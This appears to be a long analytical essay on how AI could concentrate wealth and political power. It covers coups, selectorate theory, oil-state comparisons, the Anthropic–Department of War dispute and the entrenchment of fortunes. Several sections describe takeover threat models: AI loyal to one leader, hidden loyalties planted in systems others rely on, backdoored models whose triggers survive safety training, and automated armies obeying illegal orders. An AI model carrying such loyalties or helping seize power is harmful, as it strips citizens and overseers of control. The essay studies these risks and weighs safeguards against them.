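Lovett argues that a society could treat conspicuous consumption as shameful and accumulation as wasteful, and that people would then stop admiring the rich for being rich. Some societies have come close to this. The anthropologist Richard Lee, who lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari, reported that a successful hunter had to speak modestly of his kill while others complained about how thin it was. The !Kung told Lee that this kept young men from becoming arrogant. Yet Cheng and colleagues point out that even the most egalitarian foragers have rank differences, which their norms only partly suppress.

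In larger societies, rich people have tended to find ways around such norms. Confucian writers in imperial China ranked merchants below scholars, farmers and artisans. Rich merchants responded by educating their sons for the civil service examinations, and the Qing government sold some degrees outright. The norm probably made it slower and more expensive to turn wealth into honour, but the richest families had enough time and money to do it anyway.

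Surveys of occupations partly support each side. Donald Treiman compared rankings from about 60 countries and found that people almost everywhere put doctors and professors near the top, although many professors earn less than successful shopkeepers. So esteem doesn't simply follow pay. But the rankings were very similar in capitalist and communist countries, which suggests that a government or a social movement can't easily change them.

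The Soviet Union went further than most countries in stopping private wealth from bringing rank. Party officials got the better flats, access to special shops, and deference instead, because political position had become the source of other advantages. Even if people stopped admiring wealth, the rich would still have their money and could pay people who didn't look up to them.

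## From influence to control

People who take a salary can still refuse an order. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out and that they hadn't done it. Many soldiers moved slowly, 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave in about six hours after his announcement. He had authority and a lot of influence over the army, but he lacked control because he needed hundreds of people to act and too many held back.

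AI could let someone seize control suddenly with few accomplices, because machines might not hold back where people have. Over decades, it could also weaken ordinary people's influence on their government without anyone breaking the law.

### Why rulers need other people

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, explains this dependence with selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. This coalition may be nearly half the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen generals, officials and relatives in a dictatorship.

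Suppose a country has 1,000 people, and its ruler can either split 100 units of money among his coalition or spend it on a road worth 1 unit to each person in the country. If the coalition has 500 members, each would get 0.2 from the split, so they prefer the road. If it has 50 members, each would get 2, so they prefer the money. The ruler builds the road only if he needs the support of more than 100 people. A small coalition is also more loyal. If all 1,000 people belong to the selectorate, a member who helps a rival take over has roughly a 50% chance of a lasting place in a new coalition of 500, but only a 5% chance in one of 50.

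Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone showed in 2008 that many of the book's statistical results depend on how it separates coalition size from democracy in general, so the evidence is weaker than it first looked. The basic incentive is still plausible. If AI did the work of 450 of those 500 supporters, the ruler might stop building roads. But this applies only to supporters he needs for their work, because those he needs for their votes stay in the coalition as long as elections count.

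Even a ruler with a tiny coalition has to get an army to obey. Naunihal Singh interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana and studied attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000. He argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is mainly a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid fighting one another and end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters succeed when they convince everyone else that the coup has already succeeded. In February 1981, Spanish officers held parliament at gunpoint while several generals waited to see what would happen. King Juan Carlos then appeared on television in uniform and told the army to defend the constitution. Each general now knew that the others had heard the same order, and the coup collapsed the next day.

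The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or report it. If it needs 100 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that all of them go along is only 13%. If it needs ten, the chance is 82%. Singh's work suggests that people don't decide independently, since one visible refusal encourages others. That makes it more likely that nobody refuses, but also more likely that many people refuse together.

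### When machines do the work

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Much of their work was listening, reading and filing. AI can already transcribe calls and summarise letters, so a future secret police might need very few staff for this work, and fewer people would know what it was doing.

Copies of an AI model also wouldn't make independent decisions. A million copies would probably all obey an order or all refuse it, so they would be about as much of a check on their commander as one person. This could be better or worse than a human army. A dictator whose regular troops refuse to shoot can look for a unit that will. If developers had reliably trained a model to refuse such orders, he would find no willing copies, but otherwise every copy would obey.

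In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine are similarly unsure whether AI armies would make coups easier. Fewer people would have to go along with a coup, but software could enforce rules about who may give orders more strictly than military custom does.

Company executives depend on other people too. Drago and Laine point out that exceptional work is surprisingly hard to buy. Good mathematicians, for example, are rare, employers who aren't good mathematicians themselves struggle to recognise them, and the best often care more about their subject than about pay. An employer with an excellent AI mathematician could run as many copies as the available chips allowed and assign them dull work. The employer would also no longer face the arguments that talented employees start about what the company should be doing.

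People's refusal to act against their consciences has sometimes been the last check left on power, but it is unreliable, and its past protection is easy to exaggerate. The Nazi deportations needed thousands of clerks and railway workers, and nearly all of them did their jobs.

### Routes to a sudden seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines three forms of this danger: leaders could make AI workers loyal to them personally instead of to an institution, someone could hide a loyalty in systems that other people rely on, and a small group could have sole access to the most powerful AI abilities. Davidson had previously worked on how quickly AI might improve (Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025), which is closely related because a group is more likely to have sole access to such abilities if progress is fast.

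80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, which draws on the paper, describes three kinds of people who might try to seize power. An AI company's leaders could use systems that the government and army depend on. A military commander could use machines that follow orders and cannot mutiny. A head of government, elected or not, could use AI surveillance and policing against opponents.

The head of government seems the most likely of these to succeed, because he would start with legal authority and could move gradually. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo found that open coups had become rarer since the Cold War, while elected leaders who weaken courts and opponents step by step had become more common. A company would have a harder time, because the state would have to adopt its systems widely without checking them well.

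Hidden loyalties may be technically possible. Researchers at Anthropic trained models that behaved normally until they encountered a particular trigger, and standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. 80,000 Hours notes that the experiment was not intended to study hidden loyalties. A model that reacts to one trigger is also much simpler than one that pursues somebody's interests across many situations without anyone noticing. The broader argument depends on AI systems that can do most of the work of an army or a ministry, which nobody has yet.

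### Losing leverage without a coup

Ordinary people could also slowly lose their say in government. The argument for this has three premises: people won political power because others needed their labour, automation will end that need, and governments that don't need people's labour will stop serving them.

Writers often cite *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for the first premise, but the book's argument is a little different. A rich elite that faces an angry crowd can promise to share its wealth, but the crowd knows that the elite could break the promise once everyone has gone home. Giving people the vote is more convincing because it is harder to take back. The elite does so if repression would cost more than democracy. Suppose democracy would cost the elite 20 a year in taxes, and enough soldiers and police to prevent a revolt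 would cost 30. The elite would then give people the vote, but if AI cut the cost of repression to 5, it would choose repression instead.

In this model, people's leverage comes from their ability to revolt. Jobs add to that leverage because factories and cities bring workers together and strikes hurt employers. But automating the police could damage democracy more than automating the factories. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck studied the riots that spread through rural England in 1830 and 1831, and found that places near the riots became more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform, which passed in 1832. Many of the rioters were farm labourers who were losing their winter work to threshing machines. People who were losing their economic value still helped change the constitution, although the new law gave the vote to middle-class men and not to them.

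Pensioners also pose a difficulty for the first premise. Most of them don't work, yet Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older Americans, account for about a third of federal spending. Their votes seem to protect them well. But pensioners are a minority, and their children work and expect to grow old themselves, so pensioners' success may not tell us much about a country where hardly anyone works. It does suggest that people who already have the vote would be in a stronger position than people who still had to win it.

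The second premise is right if automation goes far enough, but workers' leverage may not fall steadily before then. About 45,000 dockworkers closed ports on the American east and Gulf coasts in October 2024. After three days employers offered them a 62% pay rise over six years, and the union later won limits on automation. When machines do most of a job, the few people who can still stop them may have more leverage than before. Many others would have less, and those few might not use theirs on everyone's behalf.

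The third premise is about governments' motives. Drago and Laine give three reasons states have come to care more about their people in recent centuries. Moral and political ideas changed, countries became rich enough to help the poor, and educated, healthy and free people made states stronger. AI would make countries richer, and its effect on ideas is unclear, but it would remove much of the practical incentive to care for people. For example, a finance minister might now want good schools partly because graduates pay taxes. Without that incentive, the minister would have to want them for the children's benefit.

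*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a broader version of this argument. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation, and that all three could gradually stop serving them as AI replaces people. According to the paper, this could happen without anyone planning it, and even the rich might eventually lose control of the process.

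### Would AI states resemble oil states?

Some governments already get most of their money without needing much work from their citizens. Economists and political scientists have long debated whether oil or minerals make a country worse governed, an effect called the resource curse. Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after it. A government that relied on payments from a few AI companies might behave like one that relies on oil revenue.

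The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax people lightly and buy their support. They can also pay for more police and soldiers. Finally, oil can make a country rich without moving its people into the kinds of jobs where they learn to organise. All three explanations could apply to AI.

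Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can mislead, because countries with oil may have been undemocratic for much older reasons. They instead followed individual countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800. Countries didn't become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many tests they became more democratic.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross then reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil began to hinder democracy only around 1980. They think this is because foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. If they are right, oil is dangerous to democracy mainly when the government collects the profits.

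This complicates the proposals to tax AI profits discussed earlier. A successful tax would reduce inequality, but it could also free a government from relying on its citizens. If the tax failed, the government would be poor and dependent on the companies. One partial answer is to pay much of the money directly to citizens as a legal right. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil savings since 1982, though in most years since 2016 its politicians have paid less than the traditional formula would give. The state of a country when the money arrives probably matters too. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. Drago and Laine's best-case scenario for a world after automation is a society like Norway's, but richer, more unequal and with almost no social mobility.

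The comparison with oil is too reassuring in one respect, because oil states still need people. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the Shah's exports, and the following February his army declared itself neutral. A government with AI might have the kind of revenue that oil gave the Shah and also be able to replace the workers and soldiers he depended on.

### Who could stop it?

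Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power either because production needs them or because they could do enough damage. They think a society might deliberately keep the power to do damage widespread, with each person having enough to demand a say but not enough to cause global collapse. They compare this to people going to the gym because their jobs no longer keep them fit. They think the alternative, steering technology so that it always requires workers, is hopeless.

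The English riots support them, since labourers could burn hayricks whether or not they had work. But movements that succeed usually rely on more than damage. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to remove a government or an occupier, and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. One reason is that large peaceful crowds often persuade soldiers and officials to change sides, which wouldn't work on machines trained only to obey. And if people who want a vote had the power to do serious damage, fanatics would have it too, and governments would have a good excuse to watch everybody.

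Another reply is that states are much stronger than companies. A company that tried to take over a country would face an army, courts and police, and its data centres would stand on land that the government controls. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's fortune did not stop the Russian government from imprisoning him. The state's strength is a good reason to doubt that an AI company could seize a large country by force, but it does not protect anyone from the government itself.

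Other powerful people may offer some, since most of them would lose too. Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and regime insiders removed about two-thirds of them. But insiders face the same problem as Singh's officers: each would like the ruler to go but is safest if somebody else moves first. AI would make this worse if it let the ruler do without the insiders' troops or ministries.

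### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to lift two restrictions on how the US government could use its model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed all lawful uses. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It said that Claude couldn't yet fight reliably without human control, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law didn't address.

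On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over the Department. If the company didn't agree within three days, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress intended for possible saboteurs, or he might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department.

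The Department had a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an army can't ask a supplier for permission mid-battle. Amodei himself said that military decisions belonged to the Department. But "veto" was a strong word for two contract clauses, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Department used Claude.

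The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no sound basis for calling it a saboteur. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority didn't think this law required bad intent, and thought it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

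On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request in November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Contractors that use Claude in government work face legal risks despite the company's victory in California, because "the government only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

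The dispute supports the claim that states are stronger than companies, at least when a company has competitors. Hegseth could ignore Anthropic's refusal because other suppliers were willing. But he never got what he had first asked Anthropic for. The company kept its restrictions even though doing so hurt it badly, so the government had a great deal of influence over it but did not control it. Officials also still wanted its best work. In April they discussed its new model, Mythos, with Amodei, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Having something that nobody else could offer probably protected Anthropic more than its contract did.

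Other powerful people did object. Retired military officers, 149 former judges and several technology industry groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Seventeen former national security officials asked the court in October to reconsider, warning that its ruling would let governments "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their shared interest in limiting the government's power produced a lot of legal argument but didn't stop a competitor from taking the contract.

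Government officials resisted less than one might hope. Several agencies began cutting off Claude on the day Trump posted the order, which Lin later found unlawful. The reason given in an internal State Department instruction to cancel everything with Anthropic was "Per POTUS." Few people will risk their jobs over a software contract, so this is weak evidence of what officials would do if ordered to arrest legislators. But it is a reminder that AI would often replace people who would have obeyed anyway.

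### What employees can refuse

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers competed with it. In 2026, AI employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the pace of AI development.

A letter can show employees how many of their colleagues share a concern. Singh's officers lack this kind of information when deciding whether to resist. A letter doesn't stop any work by itself, but it gives employees leverage if their managers believe that they might leave and would be hard to replace.

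Threats to leave have worked before. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within five days. The employees defeated a board that had the legal right to dismiss him, which shows how much power skilled staff can have and that they may use it to strengthen an executive instead of restraining him.

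The more the people who build AI succeed at their jobs, the less their employers need them. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a company could lose half its researchers and hardly slow down. Staff who want permanent safeguards, such as outside oversight or protection for whistleblowers, would therefore do better to ask for them while threatening to leave still gives them leverage.

### Keeping several people's consent necessary

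If AI removes the need for many people's cooperation, laws and technical rules could restore some of that need. American missile crews already work under a rule that no single person can launch a nuclear weapon. A similar rule for AI could require several people to approve the most dangerous uses, such as deploying armed machines inside the country or changing which orders a military model will refuse.

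These people need to be independent of one another. If each has a 20% chance of agreeing to an illegal plan, three who decide independently will all agree less than 1% of the time. Three people who owe their jobs to the same leader may provide little more protection than one. Choosing them from different institutions, such as the army, the courts and the legislature, would be safer. The rule also has to cover the person at the top. Missile crews need two people to carry out a launch, but the US president can order a launch without anyone else's approval.

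Developers could also train AI systems to follow the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues for this, partly because an AI agent that always obeyed its user would help that user commit crimes. Human soldiers have a legal duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and AI soldiers should arguably have a stricter one, since they have no family or career to put at risk by refusing.

This would help most against flagrant crimes, such as arresting legislators to stop a vote. It would have done little to settle the dispute over Claude, because both sides accepted that the Department should obey the law but disagreed about uses the law might allow. A leader who controls the legislature can also change the law first. And somebody has to decide what a model should do when lawyers disagree.

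After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that trains its models to refuse illegal orders could also lose government business to one that doesn't, because a model's possible refusal may count as a security risk. The former officials made a similar point about safeguards in general. Congress could remove this disadvantage by requiring every military supplier's models to refuse the same orders. That would also answer Hegseth's complaint about private vetoes, since elected legislators would set the limits instead of a company.

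Training can fail, and copies of one model would tend to fail together. Governments could reduce this risk by using models from different developers to check one another, provided the models didn't share a flaw. 80,000 Hours also recommends inspecting models for hidden loyalties, publishing detailed rules for how they should behave, and limiting who inside AI companies can use versions that will follow any instruction. Those versions are a particular concern because an executive could use one for tasks the public model might refuse, without needing the agreement of most of his staff.

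South Korea's constitution already required Yoon to lift martial law if the National Assembly voted to end it. The rule worked that night because soldiers held back enough for lawmakers to vote. An automated army would need to be trained to show the same restraint, and the president would need to be prevented from changing that training alone.

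## Whether concentrated power would last, and whether it is a distinct risk

Yoon's attempt to rule by martial law lasted about six hours. Most concentrations of wealth and power last much longer, but very few have lasted for centuries. If the ones that AI creates broke up as earlier ones did, they could do great harm, but people could still recover. The case for a long-run risk depends on entrenchment, the process by which a distribution of power becomes hard to contest or reverse.

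### What has broken up fortunes and regimes

Cornelius Vanderbilt, who made his money from steamships and railways, left about $100 million when he died in 1877. His son William roughly doubled it in eight years, but later generations spent heavily on mansions and yachts and divided the rest among more and more heirs. When 120 of Cornelius's descendants met at Vanderbilt University in 1973, reportedly none was a millionaire.

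New fortunes also overtake old ones. Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu found that only 34 of the 400 people on Forbes' 1982 list of the richest Americans were on the 2014 list. Many of the others had died, but some had grown rich more slowly than the founders of new companies.

War can destroy fortunes much faster. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have almost always followed mass warfare, revolution, plague or the collapse of a state. In Japan, the top 1%'s share of income fell from 19.9% in 1938 to 6.4% in 1945. Inequality also fell in much of Latin America in the 2000s without any such disaster, but by far less.

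A dictator's regime usually survives his death. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. But a successor can change the regime from within. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him, supervised his education, and said in 1969 that he was leaving everything "tied up and well tied down". After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped turn Spain into a democracy. Rival states have ended other regimes by force, as Vietnam did when it drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979.

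### Families that stayed rich

Some family advantages last surprisingly long. Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti matched surnames in Florence's 1427 tax census with tax records from 2011. They estimated that people whose surnames ranked near the top in 1427 earned about 5% more in 2011 than those whose surnames ranked near the bottom, and had over 10% more wealth. The advantage was still detectable after almost six centuries, but earning 5% more is not enough to place someone in an elite.

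Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed rare surnames in England from 1858 to 2012 and estimated that 70% to 75% of a family's proportional advantage in wealth passed to each new generation. At that rate, a family with 100 times the typical wealth would have only two or three times the typical wealth after five generations. The estimates may overstate how long individual families stay rich, because people with the same surname can share other advantages, such as living in a prosperous region.

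A few families keep their wealth for much longer. The Grosvenors acquired the land that became London's Mayfair and Belgravia through a marriage in 1677, and they still own much of it through trusts, which prevent one reckless heir from selling everything.

Families can pass on advantages even after losing their property. China's Communist government took the land of the old elite around 1950 and later closed many of the schools that had educated its children. Alberto Alesina and colleagues found that the grandchildren of that elite still earn 16% more than other people today. The likeliest explanation is that families handed down skills and attitudes to work.

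This kind of persistence depends on work having economic value. Trammell and Patel expect that under full automation, children's wealth would depend only on their parents' wealth per child and the fraction passed on, and no longer on knowledge, culture or genes. The grandchildren of a dispossessed elite would then have no way to become rich, and neither would anyone else who started with nothing.

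### How AI could remove these limits

A family that owns 1% of a country's factories today does not own the workers who will run them in 30 years, and will have to pay them. Those workers will come mostly from other families. They will earn most of the income and save some of it, and a few will start competing firms. If machines did all the work instead, a family that reinvested its profits would own the new machines. If everyone reinvested at the same rate and earned the same return, the family's share would stay at 1% indefinitely.

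The young would suffer most if wages disappeared. Today most people build wealth by saving part of their wages for retirement, and the capital they accumulate also raises the wages of younger workers. Without wages, young people would depend on gifts and inheritances. Trammell and Patel point out that if people also lived much longer, someone might be fairly poor for most of her life and then thousands of times richer for her last few decades.

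Reckless heirs would remain the main natural limit on family fortunes, but their families would have a much stronger reason to restrain them. William Vanderbilt's great-grandchildren could get jobs, whereas a family that spent its capital in an automated economy could probably never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more owners to use trusts that stop descendants from spending the money quickly, and they think AI may be better than people at sticking to such commitments. Charitable foundations could also grow very large. American law requires most of them to spend about 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 30% would still grow by about 25%.

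Attitudes to risk would also affect who ended up with the most. Suppose an investment has an even chance each year of doubling or halving. Someone who puts in everything gains 25% a year on average, but one good year and one bad year leave her where she started. Someone who invests half each year and keeps the rest in cash gains 50% in a good year and loses 25% in a bad one, so she ends up 12.5% richer after one of each. Investing half follows the Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Trammell and Patel explain that if everyone saved equally and had the same opportunities, people who invested in roughly this way would eventually own nearly everything. People who began with little could catch up only by taking bigger risks, and most of them would go bust.

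AGI might also make it harder for new entrants to displace the rich, because money could then buy the talent that newcomers rely on. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In 1903 the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley, who had a large government grant, to powered flight because they were better at the work, and Langley's money couldn't buy that ability. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024), an early version of part of *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that AGI would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched. An investor could fund hundreds of startups run by AI without finding a single talented founder. People might then be important mainly because an ancestor had worked at OpenAI.

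Besides giving a ruler automated armies and officials, AI could help a regime last longer by preserving its goals. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and institutions that competently pursued them, for millions of years. Franco could leave instructions, but he couldn't control how Juan Carlos would interpret them. A future ruler could leave AI systems that had learned his goals, with exact copies stored in many places. If later versions began to drift from those goals, or a situation arose that he had never considered, officials could consult the originals.

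Their argument is about what would be technically possible, and it needs two strong assumptions. Developers would have to be able to give AI systems precise and lasting goals, which they can't reliably do now. The regime would also have to be strong enough to stop any outsider from destroying the machines. A world government might meet this second condition, but a country with powerful rivals would not, even if its AI systems were faithful.

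People could become stuck with an AI supplier even if no one planned to preserve anyone's goals. Stead and Hobbs note that a society might come to depend on AI systems because essential services couldn't run without them, or because the alternatives had disappeared. For example, a hospital that has employed no human radiologists for 30 years can't bargain with its AI supplier by threatening to go back to them.

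### How 1% could become half

If one holder's wealth grows faster than everyone else's, its share of the total keeps rising. Suppose the holder starts with a share s of world wealth and grows at a rate g each year, while the rest grows at a rate r. The holder owns half when

t = ln((1 − s) / s) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + r))

With s at 1%, g at 30% and r at 10%, the holder reaches half of all wealth in ln 99 / ln(1.3/1.1), or about 27.5 years. Everyone else's wealth grows nearly fourteenfold in that time, so people may feel that things are going very well while their share falls from 99% to half. The table shows how the time depends on the holder's growth rate.

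| Holder's growth | Everyone else's growth | Time to go from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 27.5 years |
| 20% | 10% | 53 years |
| 15% | 10% | 103 years |
| 11% | 10% | 508 years |
| 10% | 10% | never |

The result depends almost entirely on the gap between the two growth rates and how long it lasts. If the gap closed after ten years, the holder would have about 5% of world wealth, which would be enormous but far from half. The starting share matters much less. Nobody has 1% of the world's wealth now. Elon Musk's $830 billion is about 0.17% of worldwide household wealth, which is very roughly $500 trillion. At the same growth rates, he would need 38 years to reach half instead of 27.5.

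A large gap is hard to sustain. If anyone could buy shares in the holder's business, other people's savings would grow at 30% too, so the holder would have to keep most of the business private. Competitors would have to be unable to copy it for almost three decades. The holder would also have to spend very little, and governments would have to leave the fortune alone. An annual wealth tax of about 15% would cut the fortune's growth to 10%, the same as everyone else's. Once the fortune made up a large part of the world economy, it would also have trouble growing much faster than that economy.

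A single disaster that halved the holder's fortune would delay it by only about four years in reaching half of world wealth. Dividing the fortune among four equally thrifty children wouldn't delay the family at all, but when the family reached half, four people would each hold an eighth of world wealth instead of one person holding half.

The example requires one holder's wealth to keep growing faster than everyone else's. A distribution of wealth can also last if everyone's wealth grows at the same rate, so that their shares stay fixed, and this requires much weaker assumptions.

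### Would property survive?

All of this assumes that owners keep what they own. Ben Thompson doubts in Stratechery that such capable AI would still obey current property law, which is a reasonable doubt over a period as long as a century. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues more broadly in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that economists writing about the world after AGI often let some numbers change but assume that the basic structure stays the same.

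Owners might lose their capital even if the law doesn't change. *keeping capital is the challenge* warns investors that they could completely lose control of their investments. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expects AI systems to end up owning most capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets and AI systems would understand them before people did. Even an investor with shares in every listed company would not own the new kinds of assets that replaced those companies.

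These are good reasons to distrust a forecast that today's richest families will still dominate ownership in the 22nd century, but they do little to show that ownership would be widespread. When legal rights weaken, the people who physically control an asset often benefit, as many Russian factory managers did after the Soviet Union collapsed. If courts could no longer enforce orders against the operator of a data centre, the operator would gain power at the expense of ordinary shareholders.

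### Taxes, heirs and new bottlenecks

States can take fortunes away and may have good reasons to. Scott Alexander raises eight doubts about permanent inequality in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, a reply to L Rudolf L. He thinks the government might well intervene, because voters who tolerate billionaires while the economy needs entrepreneurs may be less tolerant of billionaires who are immortal and unemployed. Governments would have many schemes to choose from, and Trammell and Ho (2026) classify the main proposals for sharing out the gains from AGI in *Controlling the capital after AGI*.

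This is probably the strongest reason to expect private fortunes not to last, as long as voters still control the government. If they don't, it offers no protection, because a ruler who confiscated a trillion dollars' worth of data centres would concentrate power further. Alexander suggests that much could depend on the small technical choice of whether developers instruct their AI systems to obey the company or the government when the two disagree. He would also like the government to remain democratic after AGI, and L Rudolf L could easily agree with that.

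Private promises have held up less well than taxes. OpenAI once limited its early investors to 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to a nonprofit. As the company prepared to change its structure, Alexander wrote that this arrangement was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be. OpenAI dropped the limit when it reorganised in October 2025, just as it was becoming plausible that investors would reach it. The nonprofit got a stake of about a quarter.

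Alexander also considers whether inheritance would break up large fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune. He warns that very high returns might not make up for this, since artificial wombs and robot nannies might let rich people have thousands of children. But he still doubts that inheritance would reduce inequality much, because even if some rich people divided their money thousands of ways, others wouldn't. He may be right about the richest, since one family that keeps its fortune together is enough to preserve great inequality.

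He also has doubts about who would be rich. If everyone received $50,000 a year from the government and investments grew a thousandfold in the first year after AGI, someone who invested half of her first payment would have $25 million a year later. People born afterwards would start with $50,000 and might never catch up, so the widest gap might be between generations instead of between today's billionaires and everyone else. This society would be unequal in a different way from the one L Rudolf L describes, but the inequality could last just as long.

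Alexander suggests that people might spread out through space, where the poor would rarely meet the rich. This bears on how much inequality would bother them, but not on whether someone whose neighbors are equally wealthy would have any say over the people who own the spaceships.

A better reason to expect turnover is that value may move to new bottlenecks. IBM didn't stay on top of the computing industry for long, and Yahoo declined even as the internet grew. If AI made good software and chip designs cheap, electricity, factories and minerals might become the scarce things, and their owners could overtake the AI companies. But people who are already rich could buy power stations too, so new bottlenecks would change who is at the top more than how many people are there. Everyone else might benefit more if the new bottleneck were widely owned, as land is in some countries, or if it changed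 so often that nobody could buy control of each one in time.

### Three conditions for extreme concentration

Stead and Hobbs call power concentration extreme if AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes entrenched. The table applies these conditions to three cases.

| Case | AI enabled it | Majority severely disempowered | Entrenched |
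|---|---|---|---|
| A trillionaire in a working democracy | Yes, if AI made the fortune | No | No, while voters can tax and regulate |
| An automated autocracy | Yes | Yes | Probably, unless insiders or rival states can end it |
| A dominant AI firm under regulation | Yes | Not while the regulator can overrule it | Only if the country can't manage without it |

A trillionaire in a working democracy might have more influence than is fair, as large political donors do now. But voters could still defeat his candidates and raise his taxes. His power would become extreme only if he could turn his money into control that elections didn't affect.

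The automated autocracy is the clearest example, but it raises two problems for the definition. Many autocrats already have power and would use AI to keep it, so on a strict reading AI didn't enable them to acquire it. The definition works better if it counts the power a ruler gains when he no longer needs his supporters. Stead and Hobbs also don't say whose majority counts. A permanent dictatorship over 10 million people would disempower nearly everyone in that country, but only about one person in 800 worldwide. That would be terrible, but the rest of the world might still be able to reverse it.

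The dominant firm is hardest to judge from outside because it could move from one category to another without any obvious event. AT&T once ran nearly all of America's telephone service, but the government sued to break it up in 1974 and succeeded ten years later, and the telephones kept working. If a government used an AI company's models to run its tax office, its courts and the agency that regulated the company, it might keep all its legal powers but be afraid to use them. A practical test is whether the regulator could order the company to switch off a system next month and cope with the result.

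### Ordinary inequality and AI takeover

A society can have great inequality without this kind of entrenched power. Brazil's incomes have been among the most unequal in the world for decades, yet its voters have repeatedly replaced its presidents. Power can also be entrenched where incomes are fairly equal, as in the Soviet Union, where citizens had almost no way to remove their leaders. Reducing inequality would make it harder to buy power, but it would do nothing about a general whose power came from controlling an automated army rather than from wealth.

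The mechanism is also different. Rich people have always been able to hire help, and AI might make them richer in the usual way. But it would be new for a small group to be able to run an economy, an army and a government without most people's cooperation. If AI never made that possible, most of the remaining concern could probably be described as inequality.

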